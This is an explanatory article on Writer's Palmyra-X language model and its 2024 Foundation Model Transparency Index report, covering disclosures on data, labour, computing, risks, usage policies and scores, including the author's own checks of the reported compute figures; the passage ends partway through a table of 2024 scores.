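# Writer's Palmyra-X documentation and its 2024 report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index

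## What are Writer, Palmyra-X and the Foundation Model Transparency Index?

Writer is a San Francisco company that sells generative AI to businesses. Its language models are called Palmyra, and Palmyra-X is the general-purpose line. In February 2024 Writer reported on Palmyra-X to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring exercise led by researchers at Stanford University. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. The index uses 100 yes-or-no questions to measure how much developers disclose about these models. In May 2024 Stanford published Writer's transparency report, which contains Writer's answers, the scores and the reasons for the scores.

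Writer sells generative AI to companies, and in a July 2023 press release it called itself "the leading generative AI platform for enterprises". The models are only part of what it sells. *HELM benchmark findings showcase Palmyra LLMs as leader in production-ready generative AI* (2024), a post on Writer's site, also advertises a retrieval system that feeds relevant documents to the model, a set of guardrails, and a layer for building applications.

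### Which model was Palmyra-X?

Writer reported that Palmyra-X is a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, and has 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It takes in text and produces text. Its data go up to May 2023, and customers use it through Writer's platform. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) classify Writer as a closed developer, meaning that the model's weights are not widely available.

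The name does not settle which model this was. On its developer site Writer's *Models* page, as it stood in April 2024, had four entries under the Palmyra-X name:

| Name | Parameters | Detail given by Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-X | 43 billion | Reference to a paper on instruction tuning |
| Palmyra-X V2 | 33 billion | Context window of 8K |
| Palmyra-X-32k | 33 billion | Context window of 32K |
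| Palmyra-X V3 | 72 billion | Pretraining on over 3 trillion tokens |

(A token is a word or piece of a word. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once.)

The model in the report was almost certainly Palmyra-X V3, the only version of the right size. The name "Palmyra-X" without a version number referred to a 43-billion-parameter model, which cannot be the one in the report. The dates also fit V3. In July 2023 Writer (2023) had no Palmyra model above 43 billion parameters. By that December Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) had tested versions 2 and 3 of Palmyra-X in *HELM Lite* and gave the size of V3 as 72 billion. Writer gave the same figure for its latest general-purpose Palmyra in January 2024, a month before the report to the index. The version has to be inferred from these sizes and dates because the list of published reports in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive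 assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024) misspells the model's name and gives no version number.

HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, comes from the same Stanford centre as the index, but it measures how well models perform on tests, not how much their developers disclose. Liang and colleagues called Palmyra's HELM results "perhaps unexpectedly strong" for a model much smaller than its rivals, and V3 had the best score on the translation test. Writer's January post described the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, as covering 57 domains, but HELM Lite used only five of the 57 subjects.

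V3 was probably renamed *Palmyra X 003 Instruct*. Writer's page for *Palmyra X 003 Instruct* describes a text-only model that entered HELM in third place and led on translation, as V3 did. Writer then shortened the names again, to Palmyra X4, X5 and X6.

This investigation would be unnecessary if Writer had published a versioning protocol (a rule for how it numbers and distinguishes releases) and a change log (a record of what it altered and when). The index has an indicator for each, and Writer scored 0 on both. This matters to customers because a model behind an API, the interface through which software sends it requests, can change without the customer receiving a new file. Customers would check the change log to find out what had changed.

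### The documents behind the report

Writer drew its answers from pages on its developer site, a model card (a short standard description of a model), a data index on Hugging Face (a platform for sharing models and datasets), and its legal policies. It also used a technical report, with a "supplemented version".

Bommasani and colleagues scored only public disclosures. Information that Writer shared solely under a non-disclosure agreement could not count toward its score unless Writer also put the substance into the transparency report, which would make it public. This rule affects a company like Writer more than one with millions of individual users, because firms that sell to businesses tend to give information directly to their clients. Some developers told the Stanford team that they were considerably more open with customers than they could be in public. A customer may therefore have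 information that scored zero on the index, but a journalist or regulator reading the public record would not find it.

Writer has since changed its models page, which now compares X6, X5 and X4 by capability, context window and price. The page lists older models only in a table of retirements, which does not include V3 under that name and omits the 43-billion-parameter Palmyra-X. The page's April 2024 text is therefore better evidence of what "Palmyra-X" covered when Writer reported to the index. On another developer page, *Transparency*, Writer still refers simply to "Palmyra-X" and concedes that such models are "increasingly opaque".

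### How the index works

Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point or none. One of them, for example, concerns whether the developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, the human work of writing and labelling training examples. The indicators fall into three domains:

- 32 upstream indicators, on what goes into building a model, including data, labour and computing;
- 33 model indicators, on the model's own properties, including its capabilities, risks and safety mitigations;
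- 35 downstream indicators, on release and use, including usage policies, privacy protections and impact.

The index divides its domains into 23 subdomains. Every indicator counts equally, so a subdomain's weight in the total score depends only on how many indicators it has. The data subdomain has ten, computing has seven, and feedback has three.

Stanford launched the index in October 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that one purpose was to help people judge whether developers become more or less transparent over time. For that first edition, the researchers themselves searched the internet for public information about ten companies. Writer was not one of them, so it has no 2023 score for comparison.

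For the second edition, the Stanford team kept the indicators and the standard for each, but had developers supply the information instead of searching for it. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a search can miss information, that public documents often address an indicator only indirectly, and that searching takes a lot of work. They also wanted to give companies the chance to disclose something new.

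In December 2023 and January 2024, the team wrote to the leadership of 19 companies. 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI did not take part. The other 14, including Writer, each chose one flagship model for Stanford to score and submitted their reports in February. Stanford advised them to choose based on spending, capability and impact on society, but could not check their choices. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know which model is behind a company's API, and that a developer might have picked its most transparent model to raise its score. Four models share the name Palmyra-X, which limits what an outsider can verify about Writer, but nothing in the record suggests that Writer chose V3, the largest model on its list, for this reason.

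In March, two researchers independently scored all 1,400 developer-indicator pairs. They disagreed on 206 of them, or about 15%, and resolved those through discussion. In April, the developers saw their scores and contested them by email and video call. They could clarify an answer or disclose more information to gain a point, and the published reports therefore differ from what the companies first filed in February. Each company validated its report and approved its release, and Stanford published the results in May. Writer scored close to the average.

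The change of method could lower or raise a developer's score. In 2023 the researchers sometimes found a passage that satisfied an indicator although the company had not thought so. In 2024 they did not search for such passages, so a developer that overlooked its own documentation got a zero on that indicator. But developers could now earn points by disclosing facts they had never published, and roughly half of Writer's points came from such disclosures.

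### What earns a point

Stanford required disclosures to be explicit. For the indicator on hardware ownership, for example, a developer that trained its model on its own machines still had to state that it owned them, even if it thought this was obvious. The aim was that anyone could re-score the report and get the same result without guessing what the developer meant.

Once a developer had said something relevant, though, the scoring was lenient. Bommasani and colleagues usually gave a full point when an answer seemed worth half, and they acknowledge that some scores may be higher than the documentation warrants. Writer could therefore earn a point without answering fully, so its answers are worth reading alongside the scores, especially where the scorers had doubts.

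A developer can also earn the point by stating that it does not do something. Scores on data labour rose between the two editions largely because more companies stated that they used no data labour from outside their own organisation. Several developers of open models missed points on safety mitigations because they never stated that they had applied none.

It is less clear how far this extends to refusals. Stanford's written rule gives a developer the point if it explicitly discloses that it does not share information about an indicator. Applied literally, the rule would give all 100 points to a company that disclosed only that it shared nothing on any indicator, but Stanford plainly did not go that far. The German developer Aleph Alpha explained that it could not give outsiders access to its training data because copyright law obliged it to delete the data after use. Bommasani and colleagues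 discuss this explanation among the disclosures that earned no points.

The yes-or-no scoring also ruled out a "not applicable" answer, which some companies had asked for, saying that certain questions did not suit their business.

### Reading one row

Besides the score, each row of the transparency report gives the developer's answer (the disclosure), a reference to a supporting document, and Stanford's reason for the score (the justification). It also marks whether the information was new, meaning that it was not public before the process began. Information with a working link may still be marked as new, because Stanford also counted it as new when a developer had updated its documentation in response to the index.

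Take the row on deprecation, the retirement of old models. The indicator concerns whether the developer discloses a policy for this. Writer's reference is to a page on its developer site, Writer's *Model Deprecation Policy*, which sets out these terms:

- Writer will typically deprecate a model after two years of availability.
- It will announce the deprecation at least three months ahead.
- It will go on supporting the model for a period after that, and give at least six months' notice before support ends.
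- It will help customers move to the replacement, with documentation and support.

A scorer judges the row by whether a public policy exists and is specific enough to count as one. The score does not depend on whether three months is long enough for a bank to test and install a replacement, or on whether Writer later keeps to the policy.

Writer's later record on the two-year norm is mixed. If Palmyra X 003 is V3, it lasted well past the typical two years, because it was in Stanford's tests by December 2023 and Writer gives its deprecation date as 13 July 2026. Writer (2025) released Palmyra X5 on 28 April 2025 and will deprecate it on 14 December 2026, after less than 20 months. This breaks no current promise, since "typically" left room for exceptions and Writer has since shortened the policy. Writer still promises three months' notice and help with migration, but it has dropped the two-year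 norm and the six months' warning before support ends.

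## What did Writer disclose about data, labour and computing, and do the figures agree?

Writer disclosed much more about the computing used to train Palmyra-X than about the data or labour. It scored 6 of 7 points on computing, 5 of 10 on data, 3 of 7 on data labour and 0 of 2 on access to the data. Bommasani and colleagues list the computing figures among the facts Writer first made public through the index, and Writer gives none of them on its own *Transparency* page. Several of the figures describe the same training run, so an outsider can check them against one another, and they do not all agree.

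### Data

Writer reported a training dataset of 3 trillion tokens and named six sources:

- CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages;
- C4, a cleaned-up extract from CommonCrawl;
- GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code;
- "Books";
- ArXiv, a repository of scientific papers;
- Wikipedia.

Writer earned its five points for disclosing the dataset's size and sources, and for its answers on curation (choosing and cleaning the data), augmentation (adding to or altering the data) and the filtering of harmful content.

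Writer lists "Books" as a source without naming a collection, so the term could mean classics that are out of copyright, titles that Writer licensed, or pirated copies.

The evidence for the point on harmful content is also weak. It is a description of a toxicity filter that, according to Writer, classifies "input and output textual data". A customer's prompt goes to the model, and the filter then scores the generated text. Writer could have run the same filter over its training data, but this description does not show that it did. Writer's *Mitigating Bias* page would have been a better reference, because there the company describes removing sensitive content and flagging likely sources of bias before training.

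The six sources seem inconsistent with Writer's marketing, which had promoted its earlier Palmyra models as the only ones focused on business writing and marketing data. CommonCrawl, GitHub and Wikipedia are general sources that many developers use. Both accounts could be true, since Writer may have changed its approach as the models grew, or used business writing only in a later stage of training. But a customer who chose Palmyra for its specialised data would not find that data in the 2024 list.

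Writer's help page *Understanding our generative AI models*, updated in July 2026, describes the training data as a mix of public internet data and data licensed from third parties. For Palmyra X5, Writer also named synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, according to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. None of the six sources in the 2024 list is clearly licensed, although "Books" might be. If it isn't, either Writer began licensing data after Palmyra-X or the 2024 list was incomplete.

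Writer scored zero on the other five data indicators, which cover who created the data, how Writer selected its sources, and the data's copyright status, licences and personal information. Only one of the 14 developers scored any points on creators, copyright, licences or personal information. Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy around training data to legal risk, because a company that reveals its data may face claims if the data contain copyrighted, private or illegal material.

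The gaps still matter to Writer's customers, because a company that builds a product on Palmyra-X cannot check whether it is complying with the training data's licences without knowing what they are. Writer promises not to train its models on customer data, which protects the documents a customer uploads but does not help someone whose name and address are on a web page in CommonCrawl.

Writer scored 0 of 2 on external access to the training data. It now offers a sample of one billion tokens on Hugging Face, but does not say when the sample first became available. The sample would be about one three-thousandth of the reported dataset. Researchers could use it to see what kind of text Writer collected and how well Writer cleaned it, but not to find out whether a particular book or website was in the full dataset.

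### Copyright

Writer's one statement about copyright was that it had filtered CommonCrawl down to text free of copyright restrictions. Stanford still gave Writer a zero for copyright status, but awarded it a point on a separate indicator for aiming to use permitted data.

These scores are compatible because the indicators concern different things. A developer can disclose an aim in one sentence, but to disclose a dataset's copyright status it has to report what the dataset contains. Writer's statement about CommonCrawl covered only one of the six sources. C4 comes from the same web archive, and its creators filtered it for quality, not for copyright. Code on GitHub comes under many licences, some of which require users to credit the programmer.

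Even for CommonCrawl, the statement is hard to take literally. Copyright covers most original writing automatically, whether or not the page carries a notice. To keep only unrestricted text, Writer would have had to limit itself to pages whose owners had released them under an open licence, or pages that copyright does not cover, such as very old texts and many government documents. This would have removed most of the archive. Writer may have meant a weaker filter, such as one that dropped pages with copyright notices, but that would have left a great deal of copyrighted text in place. The statement is potentially the most important thing Writer disclosed about its data, so Writer should have described the filter to support it.

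Writer has since taken on more specific duties. In August 2025 Writer said it had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and committed itself to provide a summary of its training content and document a copyright policy. The summary would relate to the questions on which Writer scored zero in 2024. The policy would describe the measures Writer takes to comply with copyright law, so a customer could read it without learning the copyright status of the text used to train a particular model.

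### Labour

Writer reported that it hired data workers in the United States through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small online tasks. In the index, Writer scored zero on wages, worker instructions and worker protections.

Wages are the most important omission. On Mechanical Turk the client sets the price of each task, so Writer must have known what it offered. The workers' location does not establish that they earned the minimum wage, because American minimum-wage law generally does not cover independent contractors. Aleph Alpha, by comparison, stated that it employed its data workers directly, in Germany and under German labour law, which gave readers some information about their conditions.

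A general assurance would probably not have earned Writer the point. Bommasani and colleagues report that several companies promised that they paid more than the local minimum wage, or described their instructions in general terms, and that these answers fell short of the standard. Writer seems to have had written instructions, since it refers to annotation guidelines (the rules workers follow when they label data) in *Mitigating Bias*, the page it cited for its use of human labour. Researchers would need to read the guidelines to see what Writer told workers to treat as biased or offensive.

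### Computing

Writer trained Palmyra-X on its own cluster of A100 graphics processors, a type of chip that NVIDIA makes for data centres. It gave these figures:

| Quantity | Writer's figure |
|---|---|
| Processors | 1,024 A100s, with 80 GB of memory each |
| Duration | 74 days |
| Processor time | 910,832 GPU-hours |
| Computation | 8.2 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Energy | 812 MWh |
| Emissions | 207 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |

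A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Writer missed only one computing point, for environmental effects other than carbon emissions.

Neither Writer nor Stanford published the checks that follow. They are this reference's own arithmetic, based on Writer's figures and NVIDIA's specifications.

Running 1,024 processors for 74 days of 24 hours would use 1,818,624 GPU-hours, almost exactly twice what Writer reported. Writer's number would fit 512 processors running for 74 days, or 1,024 running for 37. Bommasani and colleagues repeat the processor count, the days and the GPU-hours in one sentence without mentioning the mismatch. Writer still received its points because the figures do not have to agree to earn them.

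The amount of computation makes the larger number of hours more plausible. NVIDIA (2021) gives the A100's top speed as 312 trillion operations per second for numbers stored in 16 bits, the usual precision for training. Performing 8.2 × 10²³ operations in 910,832 GPU-hours would have required each processor to average 250 trillion per second, or 80% of the top speed. Large training runs rarely get near that, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. With twice the hours, the average falls to 40%, which is ordinary.

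This also makes it less likely that the cluster stood idle for half of the 74 days, or that Writer used only half of it for this model. Either would be an innocent explanation for the GPU-hours, but the processors would still have had to run at 80% of their top speed whenever they were working.

The energy figure supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Dividing 812 MWh by the stated hours gives 0.89 kW per processor, while NVIDIA lists a maximum of 0.3 or 0.4 kW for the chip, depending on the version. Doubling the hours gives 0.45 kW, slightly above the higher maximum. This lower figure is more plausible if Writer counted little besides the chips, but 0.89 kW is possible if it also counted servers and cooling.

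The emissions and energy figures agree. They imply about 0.25 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which is reasonable for electricity from a mixed grid. But this is weak evidence that the figures are correct, because companies often calculate emissions by multiplying energy use by a standard factor. If Writer did so, any error in the energy figure would carry over into the emissions figure.

### Model size and training data

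There is another way to estimate the computation, which does not use the hardware figures at all. For each token in training, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore:

6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 72 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

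This is almost 60% more than the 8.2 × 10²³ that Writer reported. It is also more than the processors could have done in the stated time, because 910,832 A100 GPU-hours yield only 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOPs even at constant top speed.

| | Stated GPU-hours (910,832) | Full use of the cluster (1,818,624) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top speed needed for 8.2 × 10²³ FLOPs | 80% | 40% |
| Share of top speed needed for 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 127% | 63% |
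| Power per processor | 0.89 kW | 0.45 kW |

These results assume that training used the A100's ordinary 16-bit mode. NVIDIA also lists a mode with twice the top speed, for models in which many parameters are zero, but says it suits finished models better than training. The results also assume that Palmyra-X uses all its parameters for every token. Some models use only a fraction of theirs at a time, and the estimate would be lower if Palmyra-X were one of them.

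Writer may also have trained on less text than it collected. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.9 trillion tokens would take 8.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. If Writer used that much of its 3-trillion-token dataset and ran the whole cluster for all 74 days, all the figures in the report agree except the GPU-hours. However, Writer's models page from April 2024 gives over 3 trillion tokens as the amount used in pretraining.

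The computing figure may instead belong to the 43-billion-parameter version of Palmyra-X. The formula gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOPs for a model of that size trained on 3 trillion tokens, which is fairly close to Writer's number. The match could easily be a coincidence, since it depends on the assumption that Writer trained the smaller model on the same amount of text.

The figures conflict, but the arithmetic alone is not enough to tell which of them is wrong. Writer could settle the question by stating how many tokens the model processed in training and how the company counted the GPU-hours.

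The conflict between the figures does not affect the result of at least one legal test. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Writer says that all its models are below this threshold. Palmyra-X is below it on any reading of the figures, because 1,024 A100s running at top speed for 74 days could perform only 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

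### Speed of the finished model

Writer also reported that Palmyra-X took 0.701 seconds for 100 tokens on two A100 GPUs. If the model generated those 100 tokens for a single user, the reported speed is about five times faster than the hardware should allow.

Memory speed sets the limit, because a language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the processors have to read all of the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, 72 billion parameters take up 144 GB, which just fits into two 80 GB processors. NVIDIA lists a reading speed of 2,039 GB per second for the faster version of the chip, so two can read 4,078 GB per second. One pass through the parameters then takes 0.035 seconds, and 100 passes take 3.5 seconds.

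Storing a model's parameters less precisely leaves less data to read, but 100 tokens would still take longer than Writer's figure. They would take about 1.8 seconds at 8 bits per parameter and about 0.9 seconds at 4 bits, excluding any time for calculation or for communication between the two processors.

Writer's figure could still be correct if it measured the time to read a prompt. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, so Palmyra-X could have processed 100 of them in well under 0.7 seconds. The 100 tokens could also be a total across several users served together, since each pass through the parameters would then produce a token for each user. Or Writer could have used a small model to draft several tokens for the large model to check in one pass. To match Writer's time at 16 bits, each pass would have to yield about five tokens.

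A customer might wait 0.7 seconds or 3.5 seconds for a 100-token reply, depending on what Writer timed.

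## What did Writer disclose about risks, safeguards and permitted use?

Writer disclosed much more about what Palmyra-X can do than about the harm it might cause. In the index, it scored all five points on capabilities but only 3 of 17 on limitations, risks, mitigations and trustworthiness. Writer named risks and the training methods it used to reduce them, but it didn't publish measurements of how often the model produced harmful text or whether the safety training worked. Its rules for customers were more specific, although it published little about how it enforced them.

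| Subdomain | Score | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 5 of 5 | What the model can do, and how well |
| Limitations | 1 of 3 | What the model cannot do |
| Risks | 1 of 7 | Harm from accidents or deliberate misuse |
| Mitigations | 1 of 5 | Steps to reduce harm, and whether they work |
| Trustworthiness | 0 of 2 | Measured qualities such as reliability |

Writer reported Palmyra-X's results on standard capability benchmarks, and Stanford's HELM counted as the outside evaluator. Writer could also have reported the model's results on public tests for toxic and biased text, which already existed in early 2024.

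Stanford CRFM later gave developers an invented example of what such a report might contain. In it, attempts to make a model produce misinformation succeeded 80% of the time before safety training and 2% afterwards. Without numbers like these, a customer cannot tell whether a method removes most harmful output or barely changes it.

Writer warns on its current help page that its models cannot confirm the truth of what they write, and that a human editor should verify facts and statistics before publication. The warning is sensible, but an editor would also want to know how often the models get statistics wrong.

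### The paper cited for risks and mitigations

Writer cited the same paper, by its own researchers, for its one risks point and its one mitigations point. *Becoming self-instruct* (AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues, 2023) studied how to tell when a language model has learned to follow instructions. It contains neither the list of safety risks nor the discussion of safety fine-tuning and context distillation (training a model to respond without a safety prompt as it would with one) that Writer cited it for. It also has no section 4.2.1, which Writer cited.

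The paper's main contribution is a measure called the Instruction Following Score. A model without instruction training may respond to "What if people had 40 legs?" with another question because it is only continuing the text, while an instruction-trained model answers. AlShikh and colleagues collected 7,340 instructions, about half of them cut off partway, and trained a classifier to sort responses into answers and continuations. A model's score is the share of its responses that the classifier labels as answers. The version of Palmyra-X they tested scored 0.68 overall, with 0.91 on complete instructions and 0.45 on fragments. GPT-4 scored 0.88 overall.

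By design, the measure does not account for the quality of an answer, so working instructions for a phishing attack and a polite refusal to write them would both count as answers.

One experiment in the paper is slightly more relevant to safety. The researchers trained two of Meta's LLaMA models on up to 410,000 example conversations and found that the models learned the format of an answer within about 8,000. With further training, their responses to 100 questions of taste, such as whether cats or dogs make the better pet, kept shifting towards balanced or noncommittal answers. The researchers suggested that developers could stop training early to limit such changes. The experiment shows an unintended effect of training, but it concerns LLaMA models and harmless questions.

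The "Palmyra-x" in the paper was also almost certainly an earlier version of the model in the transparency report. The publication list in Writer's *Advancing AI for the enterprise* dates the paper to 5 July 2023, before Writer had a Palmyra model as large as the one in the report.

Writer may have cited the wrong document, perhaps meaning to cite its technical report on Palmyra-X. The publication list includes neither that report nor a safety evaluation of the model. The two points may still be correct, since the index's rules allowed Writer to earn them by naming risks and methods in the transparency report itself. But readers can't confirm from the citation that Writer used those methods.

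Writer's *Mitigating Bias* page describes running Palmyra-X through test cases for biased or unsafe content, often with help from outside organisations, and then adjusting the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback "or similar techniques". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. Writer does not name the outside organisations, describe the test cases or give any results. The current version of the page, *Mitigate bias in AI outputs*, makes the same claims without mentioning Palmyra-X and also gives no results.

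### Who could test the model?

Few outsiders could have filled these gaps by testing Palmyra-X themselves, because only enterprise customers could get access, and they had to state a purpose and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Writer scored 0 on both the indicator for letting outsiders query the model and the indicator for openly available weights. Stanford's HELM team tested the model, but Writer reported no comparable outside test for risks.

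Customers could run their own tests, but Writer's *Platform services agreement*, as it stood in April 2024, barred them from using the platform for benchmarking or competitive analysis to develop a competing product. A bank, for example, could have compared Palmyra-X with other models before choosing one. Publishing the comparison would have been riskier, because the agreement classed the platform itself as confidential information.

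Writer has since reworded the ban. In the current *Platform services agreement*, the condition about competing products seems to apply only to developing and training them, and no longer to benchmarking. Read literally, the agreement now forbids the bank's comparison too. Writer may not have intended this, but a cautious legal department would probably ask Writer before allowing the test.

### Explanation methods

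On its *Transparency* page for developers, Writer takes up a different problem, which is how to find out why a model produced a particular output. It lists several methods:

- SHAP estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output, by comparing results with and without that part in many combinations.
- LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the pattern.
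- Counterfactual explanations look for changes to the input that would have led to a different output.
- Attention analysis examines which earlier tokens most influenced the model as it wrote.

These are established methods, but Writer gives no example of applying any of them to Palmyra-X. Applying SHAP exactly would mean covering every combination of the input's parts, and a prompt of only 30 tokens has more than a billion. Writer would have had to use an approximation, and readers would need to know how accurate the approximation was.

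Even good SHAP results would not have supplied the missing information about risks. SHAP might show which words in a prompt led to an insulting reply, but not how often the model insults people.

Writer also lists differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data has little effect on a result. The strength of the protection depends on how much noise the developer adds, which Writer does not disclose.

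The page also promotes open-source release as a way for outside developers to audit models. That was possible for some of Writer's earlier models, and AlShikh and colleagues list Palmyra among the open-source models of 2023, but it was not possible for Palmyra-X, whose weights were closed. Writer still calls Palmyra a family of "open-source" models on its help page, updated in July 2026, though its current platform agreement requires customers to keep model weights confidential.

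### What could customers do with it?

In March 2024, Writer's *Acceptable use policy* was about a page long. It banned illegal activity, abusive content, fraud, impersonation, disinformation, academic cheating and attempts to "jailbreak" the model (get around its safety features). Customers could not use the output to train other AI models. They also could not "generate or process" sexual content, so a company moderating an online forum could not have used Palmyra-X to identify sexual posts.

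Writer's policy allowed customers to provide legal, medical or financial advice if a qualified professional reviewed it and the customer disclosed the use of AI and its limitations. It prohibited them from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as insurance, credit, employment, housing and education.

The policy conflicted with the contract on medical advice. The April 2024 platform agreement prohibited customers from using the platform to make diagnoses, provide medical advice "or perform any other medical function", even with a professional's review. Customers had to comply with both documents, so in practice the total ban applied. Writer had introduced Palmyra Med, a model for medicine, nine months before the agreement. Writer has since removed the ban and now requires a separate agreement before customers process health information protected by American law.

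Writer worded one rule on deception backwards. It forbade customers to misrepresent to people "that they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human", which literally prohibits passing off a human as a machine. Writer surely meant to prohibit passing off a machine as a human. The current platform agreement words the rule correctly, but the current policy still contains the mistake.

Writer's platform agreement set the limits on who could be a customer. Each party had to confirm that it was not on a US government list of restricted parties, and customers could not use the platform in a way that broke embargoes, sanctions or export controls. Writer did not list the countries this excluded. These terms have not changed.

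The current version of Writer's *Acceptable use policy* is much longer:

| Subject | March 2024 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | Needs professional review and disclosure | Much the same |
| High-stakes decisions | No automation | No automation, plus conditions on uses such as credit scoring and exam marking |
| Weapons | No specific rule | No development, manufacture or distribution |
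| Biometric data | No specific rule | Some uses banned, others allowed on conditions |
| Gambling and payday lending | No specific rule | Banned |
| Changes to the policy | Writer would highlight significant ones | No promise to highlight them |

Much of the new material follows the EU's AI Act. The policy bans scoring people on their social behaviour when this could lead to unfair treatment, building facial recognition databases from scraped images, and inferring workers' or students' emotions from biometric data. The conditions on "high risk" uses are also new. In 2024 a lender could use Palmyra-X to assess loan applicants as long as an employee made the decision. The lender must now also arrange human oversight, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and have procedures for managing the risks.

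### The toxicity filter

Writer's main technical safeguard against misuse is the "toxic check", the same filter it cited for its training data. Writer trained the filter as a separate model on toxic and nontoxic examples. It scores prompts and responses from 0 (toxic) to 1 (nontoxic), with a threshold of 0.5. It can also score them for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit content, and attacks on someone's identity.

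Writer does not report how often the filter is wrong. The filter could label a legitimate prompt toxic, for example when a human resources department pastes in an abusive email to get help with a complaint. It would probably also pass a well-written phishing email, which contains nothing rude.

It is also unclear whether the filter blocks toxic text or only labels it. According to Writer's *Generative AI Overview*, the model's response goes to the customer once the filters have cleared it, which suggests that they block toxic responses. But the API returns a toxicity label with each response, and a customer would have little use for the label if Writer had already removed everything toxic. Writer may block only the worst cases, or it may leave the decision to the customer, in which case a company building a chatbot would have to write the blocking step itself.

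Writer also does not explain how it handles filtering when responses are streamed. Customers can choose to receive a response as the model writes it, so a filter that needs the whole text would run only after they had received it. Writer could instead check the text in pieces.

The newer version of Writer's overview, *Understand generative AI*, mentions filtering only for generated content, while the filter's own page still covers prompts too. This may be only a change of wording. The newer version also no longer mentions Writer adding a citation if much of a response came from one source. It advises developers to check all output before using it.

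Writer promises to defend customers against claims that their use of the platform infringes someone's intellectual property. The current agreement excludes claims that arise from disabling or evading the filters, which gives customers a financial reason to leave them on. This exclusion mostly makes an existing rule explicit, because the 2024 agreement already excluded claims arising from a customer's breach of its terms, and those terms banned jailbreaking.

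### Monitoring, suspension and appeals

A toxicity filter can detect only a small part of what the policy forbids, because many of the rules concern what a customer does with the text after the model has written it. For example, if a clinic sends patients medical advice that no doctor has reviewed, the prompt and response might not show that the review was missing.

Writer also collects data on how customers use the platform, such as usage trends and performance. The agreement lets Writer use this data for any purpose once it has aggregated the data or removed identifying details, but those steps make the data less useful for identifying a customer who breaks the rules. Neither the agreement nor the policy describes how Writer investigates suspected violations.

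Writer can suspend or close a customer's account if it believes the customer has broken the policy. The platform agreement allows this in two ways. The general termination clause lets either party end the contract over a serious breach, but only after giving written notice and 30 days to fix the problem. The misuse clause lets Writer cut off access "in its sole discretion" and does not require notice or a chance to fix the problem.

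Writer did not commit to telling customers why it had suspended them. Neither the agreement nor the policy sets out an appeal procedure, so a customer who thought Writer had made a mistake would have to ask it to reconsider or go to court in San Francisco. The agreement gives no right to a refund for unused time after a termination. A wrong decision could therefore be expensive for a business that has built a product on Palmyra-X, and hard to contest without knowing the reasons.

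### Customer data

In the April 2024 agreement, Writer promised not to use "customer materials" to train its models or to develop or improve the platform. The term covered both what customers submitted and what the model generated for them.

This seems to conflict with the *Mitigating Bias* page, where Writer describes using beta users' reports of biased outputs to fine-tune the model. A reported output would normally count as customer material. Both statements could be true if beta users had agreed to different terms, which the agreement allowed, or if Writer wrote its own training examples based on the reports.

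The current promise is narrower. Writer still rules out training on customer materials, but it has dropped the words about developing or improving the platform, and its definition of those materials no longer includes generated text. Writer told Stanford CRFM in 2025 that it trains on neither inputs nor outputs, so its practice may not have changed. Customers who care about this should still check the contract, because the explicit ban on training now covers only what they submit.

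### Did Palmyra-X have a behaviour policy?

The index distinguishes an acceptable use policy, which covers what customers may do, from a model behaviour policy, which covers what the model may produce. Writer scored all three points on model behaviour policy, partly by stating that it makes no additional model-level interventions to fit a specific policy. But Writer also earned its mitigations point for safety fine-tuning, which is a model-level intervention because it changes the parameters to make some kinds of text less likely.

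The two statements could both be true if "additional" means beyond the general safety training. Writer would then have trained Palmyra-X to be less harmful overall, but made no further changes to match a particular list of allowed and forbidden outputs. The toxicity filter does not contradict this, because it is a separate model and does not change Palmyra-X.

This is probably what Writer meant, but it does not fully resolve the difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as harmful before safety training can begin. Writer told the people who labelled its data to avoid favouring any political ideology or ethnic group, and it adjusted the model after testing it for bias. Such rules are at least part of a behaviour policy, whatever Writer calls them. A year later, Stanford CRFM withheld a point over a similar contradiction in Writer's answers about Palmyra X5.

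Customers who read only Writer's answer on behaviour policy might expect Palmyra-X to attempt any request and leave the filter to catch bad results, while those who read only the answer on mitigations would expect the model itself to refuse some requests. A short list of requests that Writer had trained the model to refuse would have told customers which behaviour to plan for.

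## How did Writer score against other developers in 2024, and what changed in 2025?

Writer scored 56 out of 100 in May 2024, ranking eighth of 14 developers and just below the average of 58. In December 2025 it scored 72 for a newer model, Palmyra X5, and ranked second of 13, while the average fell to 41. Stanford had changed most of the questions by then, so the 16-point difference does not measure how much more open Writer became. Writer's rise in the ranking is better evidence that it became more open, but some of the points behind that rise came from answers that contained very little information.

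### The 2024 scores

| Developer | Flagship model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow | StarCoder | Open | 85 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 75 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous Supreme | Closed | 75 |
| IBM | Granite | Closed | 64 |
| Microsoft | Phi-2 | Open | 62 |
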